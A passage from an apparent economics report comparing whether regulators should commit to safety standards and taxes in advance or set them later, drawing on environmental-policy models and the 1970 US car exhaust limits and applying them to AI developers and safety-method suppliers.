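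There is less evidence on standards, and it is less favourable to early commitment. Requate reports that in Parry's 1998 simulations, a performance standard fixed before research gave lower welfare than an emission tax, but the difference almost disappeared when the regulator set the standard after research but before adoption. One plausible reason is that a single level fixed in advance cannot suit both successful and failed research, a problem that a menu avoids.

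### Sellers of safety methods in AI

The closest equivalents in AI are companies that test other firms' models or sell safeguards, such as filters for harmful requests. When the law creates most of the demand for what they sell, they are in a similar position to Laffont and Tirole's inventor. For example, a company that built a tool to detect models that behave differently when tested might depend almost entirely on a legal requirement to use it.

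A company selling AI safety technology probably has less power over its price than the inventor in the models. A large developer could build its own filter or test, so it wouldn't pay a supplier more than that would cost. It might also imitate the supplier's method. Requate describes a model by Fischer, Parry and Pizer in which firms can use an imperfect imitation of a new technology. No firm ends up using the imitation, but the possibility forces the inventor to lower its fee. Software and training techniques are often hard to protect, so an AI supplier could lose much of its reward to the threat of imitation even if the regulator keeps its promises.

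Measurement would also be a problem for a purchase contract. Laffont and Tirole assume the government can see that a device eliminates pollution, but a government that promised to buy a reliable detector would have to decide whether it works on AI models nobody has built yet.

A company that supplies an AI model to other businesses also sells them safety as part of the model. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies run their chatbots on the same AI company's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The AI company first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee for the model, does any further training it wants, and competes for customers.

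In the main version of the model, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents. It invests in safety only because a safer model is worth more to the agencies, which can then pay higher fees. But the provider has already spent the money by the time they negotiate, and each agency keeps part of the gain, so the provider invests as if the benefit were smaller than it is.

The shortfall can be large. Suppose each agency pays a flat subscription, bargaining gives the provider half the gain, and the provider needs four times as much data to double the effect of its safety training. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider uses only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. It invests even less if it charges by use. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates only its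 own fee.

Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with a safer chatbot takes customers from its rivals, so the provider can charge more. If the agencies do no training of their own, the provider may invest too much or too little. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results.

This is also a hold-up problem, but the customers, not the government, take part of the gain. A regulator's promise to keep a standard wouldn't change how the provider and the agencies divide the benefit, but a contract signed before the safety training could, if they could agree on how to measure the result.

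A standard can still help. Tsoy finds that if the law requires the agencies' chatbots to be safer than the agencies would choose, the provider does at least as much safety training as before, and sometimes more, because its training saves the agencies from doing their own. A very strict standard may make some agencies give up the provider's model. Tsoy assumes that everyone knows the standard before investing, so the analysis doesn't compare commitment with discretion. But like the seller in the ten-developer example, the provider gains from the standard because it makes safety worth more to its customers. If the agencies expected exemptions, they would offer less for a safer model.

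A model provider may also have to meet a standard itself, which gives it mixed motives. Better safety methods could help it sell to businesses that face strict rules, but they could also show the regulator that the provider's own model can meet a stricter standard. Whether the provider would welcome a stricter standard depends on how much of the extra cost it can recover from its customers.

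## The case that timing matters little: many competing firms

A developer without competitors holds back research because success would bring it a stricter standard. When many developers must meet the same standard, each contributes only a small part of the research the regulator sees. Holding back then barely lowers the standard but leaves the developer with higher compliance costs. Some economists conclude that a regulator who waits to set the standard gets nearly the same result as one who commits to it in advance.

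### From one developer to ten

The worked example of the lone developer can be extended to n identical developers. Each does its own research, nobody else can use the results, and they don't compete for customers. Each unit of the standard is worth 8 per developer. The regulator sees the research and sets one standard for everyone. Its best choice is 8 plus the average amount of research.

One more unit of research by a single developer therefore raises the standard by 1/n, where it used to raise it by 1. For a developer that has done k units and faces a standard of s, a little more research has three effects:

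- It saves s on the cost of compliance.
- It tightens the standard by 1/n. Each unit of strictness costs the developer s − k, so this costs it (s − k)/n.
- It adds 5k to the research bill.

The developer stops when s = (s − k)/n + 5k. Since all developers do the same amount, s = 8 + k, and the condition becomes

8 + k = 8/n + 5k, which gives k = 2(1 − 1/n).

With one developer this is the earlier condition, and research is zero. As n grows, research approaches the committed level of 2.

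| Developers | Research by each | Standard | Total bill of each | Society's net gain per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 34 | 38 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| Any number, with commitment | 2 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The loss to society is 8/n² per developer, so it shrinks much faster than the shortfall in research as n grows. Two developers do only half the research they would do under commitment, but society gets three quarters of what commitment would add.

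Developers would prefer the top row, where their bills are lowest. Two of them could agree to do no research, and each would then pay 32. But if one kept to the agreement, the other could do about 0.94 units of research, which would cut its own bill to 30.1 and raise its partner's to 35.9. They would therefore need some way to check on each other.

The result depends on each developer's weight in the regulator's calculation, so a count of developers can also mislead. Suppose one of the ten makes up half the industry, the other nine share the rest equally, and all costs and benefits scale with size. The small developers still do 1.8 units of research relative to their size, but the large one does only about 1.05. The average weighted by size is about 1.4, which is lower than with four equal developers.

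### The result for taxes and permits

The formal result that timing matters little comes from models of technology adoption. *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology* (Requate and Unold, 2001) models many polluting firms with different costs, each deciding whether to install a cleaner technology that already exists. If the regulator knows about the technology, it can achieve the best level of adoption whether it sets its policy before or after the firms decide.

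Let p be the price of a unit of pollution, either a tax or the market price of a permit. A firm installs the technology if

saving in clean-up costs + p × reduction in its pollution > fixed cost of installing it.

A regulator that waits will set its policy so that p, the price of pollution, equals the harm done by the last unit of pollution, given the equipment firms have by then. Firms can predict that price, but none of them can change it. At that price, a firm saves as much by switching as society does, so the firms that switch are those whose switching benefits society overall. A regulator that commits can do the same calculation in advance and announce the same price.

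The regulator does have to anticipate the technology. Requate and Unold find that if it set the tax or the number of permits before the technology was available, firms adopt too much under the tax and too little under permits. The old tax is now too high, while the permit price falls as firms adopt, which lets the others put off switching. Their 2003 follow-up won an award from the European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists, largely for analyzing what a single firm would do given the other firms' choices, whereas earlier work had added up the savings of a whole industry. The follow-up also found an exception when all firms are identical, because a tax fixed in advance can then leave each of them indifferent about switching. In that case the number that adopt is undetermined, as Dijkstra and van Soest (2003) note in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments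 in Abatement Technology*.

This result is about adoption, not research, but Requate's survey argues that it carries over when each firm's research is useful only to itself. A developer that reworks its training process in ways others couldn't easily copy would roughly fit this case.

The survey also reports a condition that Kennedy and Laplante found in 1999. If every unit of pollution does the same harm, the right tax doesn't depend on the technology, so the regulator never wants to change it, even with a single firm. The worked example has this property, since a unit of safety is always worth 8. A lone developer that paid a charge of 8 for each unit of safety it failed to provide would do research of 2 regardless of when the regulator set the charge. The ratchet effect arises in the example because the regulator uses a standard, and the best standard depends on the research. When harm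 rises more than proportionally with pollution, the right tax also depends on the technology, and timing matters if there are few firms.

### A laboratory test

*Timing of Environmental Regulation and the Adoption of Low-Pollution Technologies* (Vidal-Melia, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) tested the result with people playing the part of firms. It compared taxes and permits, each set either before or after the players decided whether to adopt cleaner technology. Adoption came close to the best level in all four cases. Slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Commitment Timing to Environmental Policy and the Adoption of Low-Pollution Technologies* (2022), describe industries of ten players with five different starting technologies. The four players with the highest clean-up costs ought to invest. In these earlier results, permits set after the adoption decision did slightly worse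 than the other three policies.

This is encouraging for discretion, because ten players are far fewer than the theory assumes. But the regulator that moved second followed a rule for adjusting its policy to the adoption it saw, so the players didn't have to guess how it would react. They were also choosing whether to install a known technology, and no version of the experiment included a standard.

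### When only the firms know the costs

With many small firms, waiting can even be better. D'Amato and Dijkstra, in *Technology Choice and Environmental Regulation under Asymmetric Information*, confirm that timing is irrelevant when everyone knows what the new technology costs to run. They then suppose that only the firms know whether this cost is high or low. A regulator that commits must choose a compromise that turns out too strict or too lenient, while one that waits can learn the cost from the number of firms that adopt. In one of their numerical examples, about 62 per cent of firms adopt when the cost is low and 38 per cent when it is high, so the regulator can tell the two cases apart and set the right policy.

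A lone developer would have a reason to disguise its costs, as the carmakers do in Yao's model, but a small firm doesn't, because its own choice doesn't noticeably change the percentage. However, the inference requires the regulator to see what each firm has adopted, which is easier with factory equipment than with a training technique.

### One firm, and then two

The equivalence can fail with a single firm, and commitment is sometimes the worse option when it does. Amacher and Malik (2002), in *Pollution taxes when firms choose technologies*, study a firm that must choose between two kinds of equipment. The cleaner kind has a higher fixed cost but makes each unit of clean-up cheaper. When the tax rises high enough, the firm switches to the cleaner kind and its pollution drops suddenly, so no tax can produce the levels in between, one of which may be the best.

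In a made-up example, a firm emits 10 units of pollution unless it cleans some up. Cleaning up a units costs a²/2 with its present equipment, or a²/4 plus a fixed 6 with cleaner equipment. The harm from e units of pollution is 0.375e². The total cost to society is lowest, at 21, if the firm switches to the cleaner equipment and cleans up 6 units. A tax of 3 per unit of pollution would lead a firm that had already switched to clean up exactly 6 units. But a firm that knows the tax will stay at 3 keeps its present equipment, because its total bill, including the tax, is 25.5, compared with 27 if it switches. It switches only when the tax passes about 3.46, and then it cleans up almost 7 units. The lowest total cost to society that the regulator can achieve by committing to a tax is about 21.5.

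If the regulator waits, the firm knows that keeping its present equipment would mean a tax of about 4.3 and a bill of 33.7, so it switches equipment. The regulator then sets the tax at 3, and society gets the best outcome. With other numbers, the regulator may prefer to commit. Amacher and Malik note that firms do sometimes move first. In their example, Swedish paper mills adopted chlorine-free bleaching when a tax on chlorine emissions was only a possibility, and the tax followed two years later.

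A second firm can make a large difference. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) describes firms that refuse to invest so that the government will have to abandon a regulation. In the model, a firm that hasn't invested can cut pollution only by producing less, and the lost output would be worth more than the cleaner air. The government therefore won't enforce the limit, and the firms know it. A tax may not solve this problem, but tradable permits issued after firms have decided whether to invest can solve it if there are at least two firms. A firm that refuses to invest then has to buy permits from one that has invested, which costs it money and benefits a competitor. If every firm invests, no permits need to be traded.

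### A standard that depends on everyone else

An ordinary safety standard has no such market. Requate notes that the neutrality result does not extend to a uniform standard when firms differ, because the standard makes some firms pay more than others for the last unit of clean-up. A second difficulty arises even with identical firms when research is all or nothing.

Suppose a regulator that waits faces ten developers, each with the figures of the first example: a strict standard worth 90 to the public, and a compliance cost of 100 with existing methods or 30 with a new one that costs 50 to research. The regulator imposes the standard if the average compliance cost is below 90, which requires at least two developers to have the new method. If only one developer does the research, it wastes 50, because the regulator drops the standard anyway. If nine do it, the regulator imposes the standard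 whatever the tenth does, so the tenth is better off paying 80 for research and compliance than 100 for compliance alone. Either all ten do the research or none do. A credible promise to impose the standard rules out the outcome in which none do, so commitment is valuable here even though no single developer can change the regulator's decision.

*Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies* (Karp 2008) proves this for a large number of small, identical firms. Each firm's uncertainty about the regulator is really uncertainty about the other firms. Tradable permits avoid the problem because each firm that invests lowers the permit price, which makes investing less attractive to the next firm. There is then only one outcome, and it is the best one whether the regulator moves first or second.

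Karp also shows that the problem may disappear if firms have slightly different private information about costs. Only one outcome then survives, and it is the best that a uniform standard allows. The reasoning works in the example if there are many developers. A developer with no idea what share of the others will do the research might treat every share as equally likely. Research saves it 70 whenever more than a seventh of them do it, so it expects to save 60, which is more than the 50 the research costs. Society also gains from the research as long as it costs less than 60. This reassuring result requires developers to reason in a very particular way. They would also all prefer that nobody do the research, since they would then pay nothing, and an industry association could help them settle on that outcome.

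### Many laboratories, one patent

So far the developers have all been users of safety methods, and each has kept its own results. But if many laboratories race to invent a method and the first to succeed gets a patent, developers face a single seller. Requate gives this as the reason timing becomes crucial again in models of invention.

The ten developers would each pay up to 70 for a new method under a strict standard but only 5 under a relaxed one. Suppose any laboratory can try to invent the method at a cost of 100, with an even chance of success, and one of those that succeed gets the patent. If the regulator credibly promises to impose the strict standard after a success, the patent is worth 700 and six laboratories enter. If the laboratories expect the regulator to relax the standard before developers buy, the patent is worth 50 and none enter. Free entry into research does not protect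 the laboratories from hold-up, because the regulator's choice of standard determines the value of the patent they all compete for.

Six laboratories are also too many. Each considers its own chance of winning but ignores that it mostly takes that chance from the others. Across the ten developers, society gains 600 from the strict standard if the research succeeds, and 50 from the relaxed standard if it fails. Two laboratories would be best, with a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds and an expected net gain of 0.75 × 600 + 0.25 × 50 − 200 = 262.5. With six, duplicated research uses up the whole gain, and society would have done better with no research.

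Published models of such races differ on how much research firms will do. In a 1995 model by Biglaiser and Horowitz, summarised by Requate, every firm in a competitive polluting industry can do research, and any that succeeds patents its method and licenses it. The regulator waits for the results, then commits to a tax equal to the harm from pollution and a standard specifying which firms must adopt the best method. This produces the right amount of pollution, output and adoption, but too little research.

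In Parry's 1995 model, firms can freely enter both research and the polluting industry, and the tax is fixed before the research. A higher tax lets the patent holder charge more and drives some polluting firms out of business. If nobody can imitate the patented method, the best tax is therefore lower than the harm from pollution. Creti and colleagues interpret the lower tax as a way to restrain the patent holder's price. If imitation is possible, the best tax can be higher or lower than the harm.

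Less is known about the intermediate case, in which two inventors both stay in the market. Requate (2003), in *Commitment and Time Consistency of Environmental Policy and Incentives for Adoption*, finds that setting policy after the research but before adoption is always better than waiting until after adoption, but that neither is always better than committing before the research. He only sketches the extension from one seller to two.

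Creti and colleagues model two sellers who compete on price and quality. When the two technologies are equally good, cost the same to make, and together serve every polluting firm, the paper's formulas give the same tax whether the regulator sets it before or after the sellers invest. Either way, each seller puts only two thirds of the best amount into quality. Research can therefore be too low even when timing makes no difference. The ten developers in the worked example come close to the right amount only because each keeps the whole benefit of its research. If the others could have used the results for free, the best amount for society would have been more than 2 units each, but a promised standard of 10 would still have produced only 2.

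## The case for discretion: taxes and a few rivals

When many developers share a standard, a regulator does little harm by waiting to set it, because no single developer can influence the standard. Some economists also argue that a firm's influence can be useful. A developer may do more research if the results could lead the regulator to tighten a standard and so burden its competitors, or to lower a tax the developer pays. This incentive exists only if the regulator stays free to react, so committing in advance can reduce research.

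### Raising rivals' costs

A firm that has found a cheap way to meet a stricter standard may gain from it if its competitors' costs rise by more than its own, because they will have to raise their prices and will lose customers. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Puller cites Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. Puller also discusses the chemical company DuPont and the oil company Unocal at more length.

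His condition for a monopolist's research had three terms. A firm with competitors has five:

own cost saving + gain from rivals' higher costs = cost of the stricter standard + loss from spillovers + cost of the research

Two of these terms are new. Research that leads the regulator to tighten the standard also raises rivals' costs, which benefits the firm, and rivals may copy some of the results. The firm's own cost of meeting the stricter standard is the ratchet effect, as before. Under commitment, research can't change the standard, so the gain from rivals' costs and the ratchet effect both disappear. Discretion therefore gives a firm more reason to do research than an equally strict fixed standard would, as long as the gain from rivals' costs is larger than the ratchet effect.

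In the worked example, two developers that don't compete for customers each do 1 unit of research under discretion and 2 under commitment. Suppose now that they do compete, and that each unit of compliance cost borne by one is worth half a unit to the other. (Half is the right ratio in the market Puller simulates, where two firms choose how much to produce.) At the margin, research tightens the standard by half a unit for each unit of research, which costs each developer 4. The developer doing the research also gains 2 from its rival's extra cost. With no spillovers, the condition becomes

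(8 + k) + 2 = 4 + 5k, which gives k = 1.5.

Rivalry therefore closes half the gap between discretion and commitment. If the developers' gains come from customers who pay higher prices, society's net gain per developer rises from 38 to 39.5, compared with 40 under commitment. Rivalry would close the whole gap only if each developer gained everything the other lost.

Puller's simulation of two equal firms gives a similar picture. He uses the same cost figures as for the monopolist and assumes that neither firm can copy the other:

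| | No regulation | Discretion | Commitment | Regulator chooses the research as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Research by each firm | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Welfare | 0.178 | 0.265 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| Share of the possible gain | – | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Under discretion, the monopolist did no research. With rivals, each firm does about four fifths of the research it would do under commitment, and society loses almost nothing. Puller reports that rivalry still offsets most of the ratchet effect when research costs are higher or lower.

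These results make discretion almost as good as commitment for equal firms, but no better.

### When one firm is ahead

Puller also simulates two firms, one of which finds the standard harder to meet. A parameter in his cost formula sets how much the first units of strictness add to a firm's production cost. He fixes this parameter at 0.25 for the stronger firm and raises it from 0.25 to 0.90 for the weaker one.

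When the gap is small, the stronger firm has almost no reason to do extra research under discretion, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the weaker firm competing. When the weaker firm's number is between about 0.55 and 0.75, the stronger firm does more research under discretion than under commitment. From 0.6 to 0.8, the regulator sets a standard so strict that the weaker firm leaves the market. The stronger firm's research lowers the cost of a strict standard enough to justify the loss of competition, and the firm is rewarded with a monopoly. Consumers gain in this range and pollution falls. Above 0.8, the regulator gives up on regulating, and both firms keep polluting.

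This is Puller's best evidence that discretion can produce cleaner technology than commitment. But he plots only the stronger firm's research, which may rise while its competitor's falls, and he compares research and standards under the two timings but not welfare.

That happens in the worked example if each unit of the standard costs the weaker developer 8 more than it costs the stronger one, with the same rivalry as before. Under commitment, the best standard is 5 and each developer does 1 unit of research. Under discretion, the stronger developer increases its research to about 1.2 units but the weaker one does none, so total research falls from 2 to about 1.2. The standard falls to about 4.6, and society's net gain from the two developers together falls from 20 to 17.5.

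A real regulator may also hesitate to drive a firm out. According to Puller, when the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that a standard set at the more efficient firm's level would raise antitrust concerns. A leader that expects the regulator to protect its competitor has less reason to do the extra research. Puller attributes another approach to Innes and Bial, in which the regulator uses the rivalry by combining a tax with different standards for different firms.

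### Why a tax reverses the incentive

A firm under a standard may hold back research to keep the standard lenient, but under a tax on harm it may do extra research to lower the tax. Research reduces the harm the firm does. If each further unit of harm is worse than the last, the units that remain are less damaging, so a regulator that sets the tax after the research will set it lower.

*To Commit or Not to Commit* (Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 2001) studies this incentive in a monopoly. It finds that when the government cannot commit, the tax is generally lower, while research, profits and welfare are all higher.

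Moner-Colonques and Rubio (2015), in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy*, compared their result with what happens under a standard. Their standard is a cap on the firm's total pollution. Each unit of output creates one unit of pollution, and each unit of what the paper calls innovation removes one. In their numerical example, the outcomes are:

| | Best outcome | Commitment to a tax or cap | Discretion with a tax | Discretion with a cap |
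|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | – | 41.7 (if a tax) | 30.6 | – |
| Research | 24.5 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| Output | 36.8 | 28.2 | 33.7 | 28.0 |
| Pollution | 12.3 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| Share of the highest possible welfare | 100% | 93.6% | 98.7% | 89.8% |

A monopolist would do only about 12.2 units of research if it expected the tax to stay at 30.6. It does 20.8 because its research also lowers the tax to that level.

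The lower tax also reduces output less, which matters because a monopolist already produces too little in order to keep its price high. A regulator that commits needs a high tax to encourage research and has to accept the lost output, while a regulator with discretion gets more research from a lower tax.

With a cap, the firm does less research because doing less leads the regulator to allow more pollution. Commitment is better in that case, and committing to a tax works as well as committing to the equivalent cap.

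Under a tax, discretion loses its advantage if every unit of pollution does the same harm. In a second example, Moner-Colonques and Rubio set that harm at 60. A regulator that waits sets the tax at 22, however much research the firm has done. This is far below the harm because the regulator doesn't want to reduce the monopolist's output further. The firm does 8.8 units of research, and welfare is 80 per cent of the highest possible level. A regulator that commits sets the tax at 45.4, which raises research to 18.2 units and welfare to 92 per cent. With a cap and discretion, the firm does no research and welfare is only 50 per cent.

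Kennedy and Laplante's result that timing doesn't matter when harm is constant fails for this monopolist, because the regulator's aims change. It first uses one tax both to encourage research and to avoid a further loss of output, but once the research is done, it cares only about output.

In an earlier model, published as *Does Government Precommitment Promote Environmental Innovation?*, Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1998) found that a monopolist makes more effort to reduce pollution when the government keeps its discretion over a tax, but that welfare is always higher when it commits to the tax in advance. Moner-Colonques and Rubio point out that this model assumes constant harm and a technology that reduces pollution per unit of output.

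All these results concern a firm that pays the tax itself. A company that sells safety methods to others earns less when the tax falls.

### Adding a second firm

Competition weakens the case for discretion under a tax, although it helps discretion under a standard. Puller's condition shows why. Under a tax, the two terms that depend on the regulator's response change sides:

own cost saving + gain from the lower tax = loss from rivals' lower tax + loss from spillovers + cost of the research

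A firm that does enough research to lower the tax also lowers it for its competitors. Those competitors produce more, and the price falls.

In *The timing of environmental policy in a duopolistic market*, Moner-Colonques and Rubio (2015) extended their comparison to two equal firms. With a cap, commitment always produces more research and higher welfare. With a tax, whether commitment does better depends on how expensive research is relative to the harm from pollution.

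Adding a second firm to their first one-firm example, with all other numbers unchanged, reverses the result for a tax, so that commitment now does better than discretion. Calculations from their model give 15.2 units of research per firm under commitment and 14.5 under discretion, with welfare at 96.3 and 95.4 per cent of the highest possible level. With a cap and discretion, each firm does 14.4 units and welfare is 95.3 per cent of the highest possible level. If research costs four times as much, discretion with a tax again does better than commitment, with 6.2 units per firm against 5.9, though welfare is less than half a per cent higher.

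With two firms, Moner-Colonques and Rubio find, as Puller does, that discretion reduces research under a standard and that the welfare loss is small. Puller's standard limits the harm from each unit of output, so it is closer to an AI safety standard that applies to every use of a model. Moner-Colonques and Rubio's standard is closer to a cap on the total harm a developer may cause.

Under a tax, commitment also gives higher welfare when two competing firms' products are more alike, according to a model by Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak that Dijkstra describes in the paper discussed below. Lowering a competitor's tax costs a firm more when their products are close substitutes.

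The results for a tax favour commitment more as the number of firms grows. *To Commit or Not to Commit* extends the monopoly result to a few firms but finds the opposite for a large number. A later paper by Basak, Petrakis and Xepapadeas, *Welfare Enhancing Time Consistent Environmental Policies in fixed-numbers and free-entry Oligopolies*, similarly finds that discretion gives more research and higher welfare in fairly concentrated markets, while commitment does so in less concentrated ones.

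This seems to conflict with Requate and Unold's finding that timing doesn't matter when many firms face a tax. But the firms in their model only decide whether to install a technology, and the regulator doesn't have to correct for monopoly pricing. In the models of Petrakis and Xepapadeas, firms also keep their output low to raise prices, so the regulator again has to address two problems with one tax.

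### When influence helps and when it hurts

Dijkstra (2002), in *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy*, finds that when everyone has the same information, discretion can beat commitment only if commitment falls short of the best outcome and firms can influence the later policy. If no firm has any influence, a regulator that commits can announce the policy it would have chosen later, so it does at least as well as it would under discretion.

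Both conditions are necessary for discretion to be better than commitment, but they aren't sufficient. Moner-Colonques and Rubio's two-firm model with a tax, for example, meets both, yet commitment is better in it when research is cheap relative to harm.

Dijkstra's own model shows that influence can also lead to too much investment. In the model, a firm invests in extra capacity, which makes it want to produce more. If the regulator limits output directly but can't commit, it will allow a larger plant to produce more, so the firm builds a plant that is too large. He gives the example of Schiphol airport in the Netherlands in the 1990s, which had an annual noise quota but scheduled so many flights that it had used up the quota by October. Closing the airport for the rest of the year wasn't a credible option, so the government tolerated the violation.

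With a tax, the same firm builds too small a plant, because a larger one would lead the regulator to raise the tax. Safety research has the opposite effects because it makes a strict policy cheaper for the firm, while extra capacity makes it more costly. An AI developer might expand its computing capacity or customer base before the regulator sets a rule, so that a strict rule would be more disruptive. Discretion could then encourage rapid growth while discouraging safety research.

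In Dijkstra's model, commitment gives the best outcome with either instrument if the firm can choose how much to invest. Commitment to a tax can fail when the investment is all or nothing, such as building a plant. To discourage a plant that isn't worth building, a regulator that commits may have to set a tax that is too high for the firm without the plant. A regulator that waits can set the right tax for the firm without the plant, because the firm knows that building it would bring a higher tax.

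### When the firm knows more

In the single-firm model of D'Amato and Dijkstra, whether the regulator should commit or keep discretion depends mainly on the policy instrument, even though waiting lets an uncertain regulator learn. The cleaner technology in that model is worth installing even if it turns out to be expensive to run.

Under a pollution cap, the regulator learns little by waiting. Discretion also discourages investment, because a firm with the new technology gets a stricter cap. Commitment is therefore better except over narrow ranges of the installation cost. Under a tax, a firm that invests gets a lower rate, so discretion encourages investment and is usually better.

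The regulator may learn something more useful if the uncertainty is about harm instead of costs. D'Amato and Dijkstra describe Malik's 1991 model, in which the regulator discovers how harmful pollution is only after the firm has invested. Waiting lets the regulator set the right cap, but the firm invests too little in order to get a lenient one. In Tarui and Polasky's simplified version, the firm invests too little under a cap and too much under a tax. The extra research a tax produces can therefore be wasteful.

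### The reply from the commitment side

Supporters of commitment can point out that these results change easily. The advantage of discretion under a tax depends on rising marginal harm, on how research reduces pollution, and on the number of firms. Puller's warning about his formulas and parameters also applies to his two-firm results. For AI, a regulator would have to know whether each additional unit of harm is worse than the last, but it can't yet measure those units reliably.

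The case for discretion also depends on the firm being able to keep competitors from copying its results. When competitors can copy a safety method, a stricter standard does little to disadvantage them, and in Puller's simulations the gain from discretion fades. A developer that could keep its method secret or patent it might do research to raise rivals' costs, but other developers would then be slower to become safer.

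The regulator's motives also matter, and most of these models assume that it maximises welfare. Puller shows that, for identical firms and under certain conditions, a regulator that favours consumers or firms will still tighten the standard when research makes compliance cheaper. That preserves the incentive to raise rivals' costs, but the resulting standard may not be a good one. Under a tax, a regulator that gives in to lobbying might lower the rate even for a firm that had done no research, so the firm would not need research to earn the reduction.

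The most serious objection is that these papers mostly compare discretion with a single level fixed in advance, but a regulator can also commit to a contingent rule. In Moner-Colonques and Rubio's one-firm model, the regulator could publish a schedule that lowers the tax as the firm does more research. If the schedule used the rates the regulator would choose under discretion, the firm would do the same 20.8 units of research as under discretion, and a better schedule might get closer to the best outcome. Dijkstra likewise notes that a government able to tie its tax to the firm's investment decision could always reach the best outcome.

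For this to work, the regulator would have to observe the research, as it must under discretion, and know enough beforehand to write the schedule, which discretion doesn't require. So these models are a good argument against promising a fixed tax to one or two firms, but not against commitment in general. For standards, they mostly support commitment.

### The models compared

The table shows what is higher under commitment than under discretion. "Research" includes investment in cleaner equipment and, in Dijkstra's model, in capacity. "Both" means research and welfare. The entries for Moner-Colonques and Rubio's one-firm model with constant harm apply when pollution is a bigger problem than the monopolist's low output.

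| Model | Firms | Instrument | Commitment raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puller | One | Standard | Both |
| Puller | Two, equal | Standard | Both, slightly |
| Puller | Two, moderately unequal | Standard | Not the stronger firm's research; welfare not compared |
| Moner-Colonques and Rubio | One | Cap | Both |
| Moner-Colonques and Rubio | Two | Cap | Both |
| D'Amato and Dijkstra | One, with private information | Cap | Usually both |
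| Malik | One, with uncertain harm | Cap | Research; welfare depends on the case |
| Dijkstra | One | Limit on output | Welfare only |
| Dijkstra | One | Tax | Both, but depends on cost if the investment is all or nothing |
| Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1998) | One | Tax | Welfare only |
| Petrakis and Xepapadeas (2001) | One or a few | Tax | Generally neither |
| Petrakis and Xepapadeas (2001) | Many | Tax | Both |
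| Basak and colleagues | Fairly concentrated market | Tax | Neither |
| Basak and colleagues | Less concentrated market | Tax | Both |
| Moner-Colonques and Rubio | One, with constant harm | Tax | Both |
| Moner-Colonques and Rubio | Two | Tax | Both if research is cheap relative to harm; neither if it is expensive; research only in between |
| D'Amato and Dijkstra | One, with private information | Tax | Usually neither |
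| D'Amato and Dijkstra | Many, with private information | Tax or permits | Not welfare; research can be too high or too low |
| Requate and Unold | Many, with different costs | Tax or permits | Neither |

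## What firms did when standards were announced in other industries

In the models, firms hold back research, do extra research or simply prepare for the standard, depending on how many firms there are and what form the rule takes. Governments have set demanding standards for cars, refrigerants, petrol and light bulbs, often years in advance, so there is some record of how firms have responded.

### The exhaust limits of 1970

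In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent within five or six years. No existing technology could achieve this (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016).

Carmakers had done little about the problem until then. In 1961 they voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device that reduced fumes leaking from the engine, but they did not actively develop other controls, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). They met California's first exhaust standards, issued in 1966, by modifying their engines. California had also created a standard driving test for measuring exhaust, so regulators had a way to check compliance before anyone knew how firms would achieve it.

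Congress later postponed all three of the 1970 limits and relaxed one of them:

| Pollutant | Limit announced in 1970 (grams per mile) | Original model year | Postponed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981, relaxed to 1.0 |

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforced the law, had little power to relax the limits. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that the agency's head could suspend them for one year if carmakers couldn't meet them. American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester applied for a suspension, according to the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). The EPA set interim limits for 1975, but the carmakers found even these too strict. Time magazine reported that Henry Ford II promised to look for administrative,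 legislative and legal ways to soften both the interim and the final limits. Congress granted longer delays in 1977.

The technology did arrive, and in 1975 most carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which remove carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from exhaust. A more advanced version that also reduced nitrogen oxides followed around 1981. Lee Iacocca, a Ford executive, had warned that the limits could stop car production altogether. Cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026).

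### What the patents show

Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 emission-control patents that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose steeply in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around 1990, when Congress tightened the limits for cars sold from 1994. Of the fifteen firms with the most patents, ten were component suppliers, such as Engelhard and Corning, and five were carmakers, three of them Japanese.

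This is roughly what one would expect if firms do research because they believe a standard is coming. The quiet 1980s also fit, since Congress announced no stricter limits then.

The decline after 1975 is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues think the 1977 postponement may have reduced the pressure to innovate, but patenting began to fall before Congress voted. They also suggest that the industry had developed the more advanced converter by the mid-1970s but doubted it could perfect the device in time. In that case, patents may have fallen because most of the inventing was done and the remaining work was engineering, which produces fewer patents.

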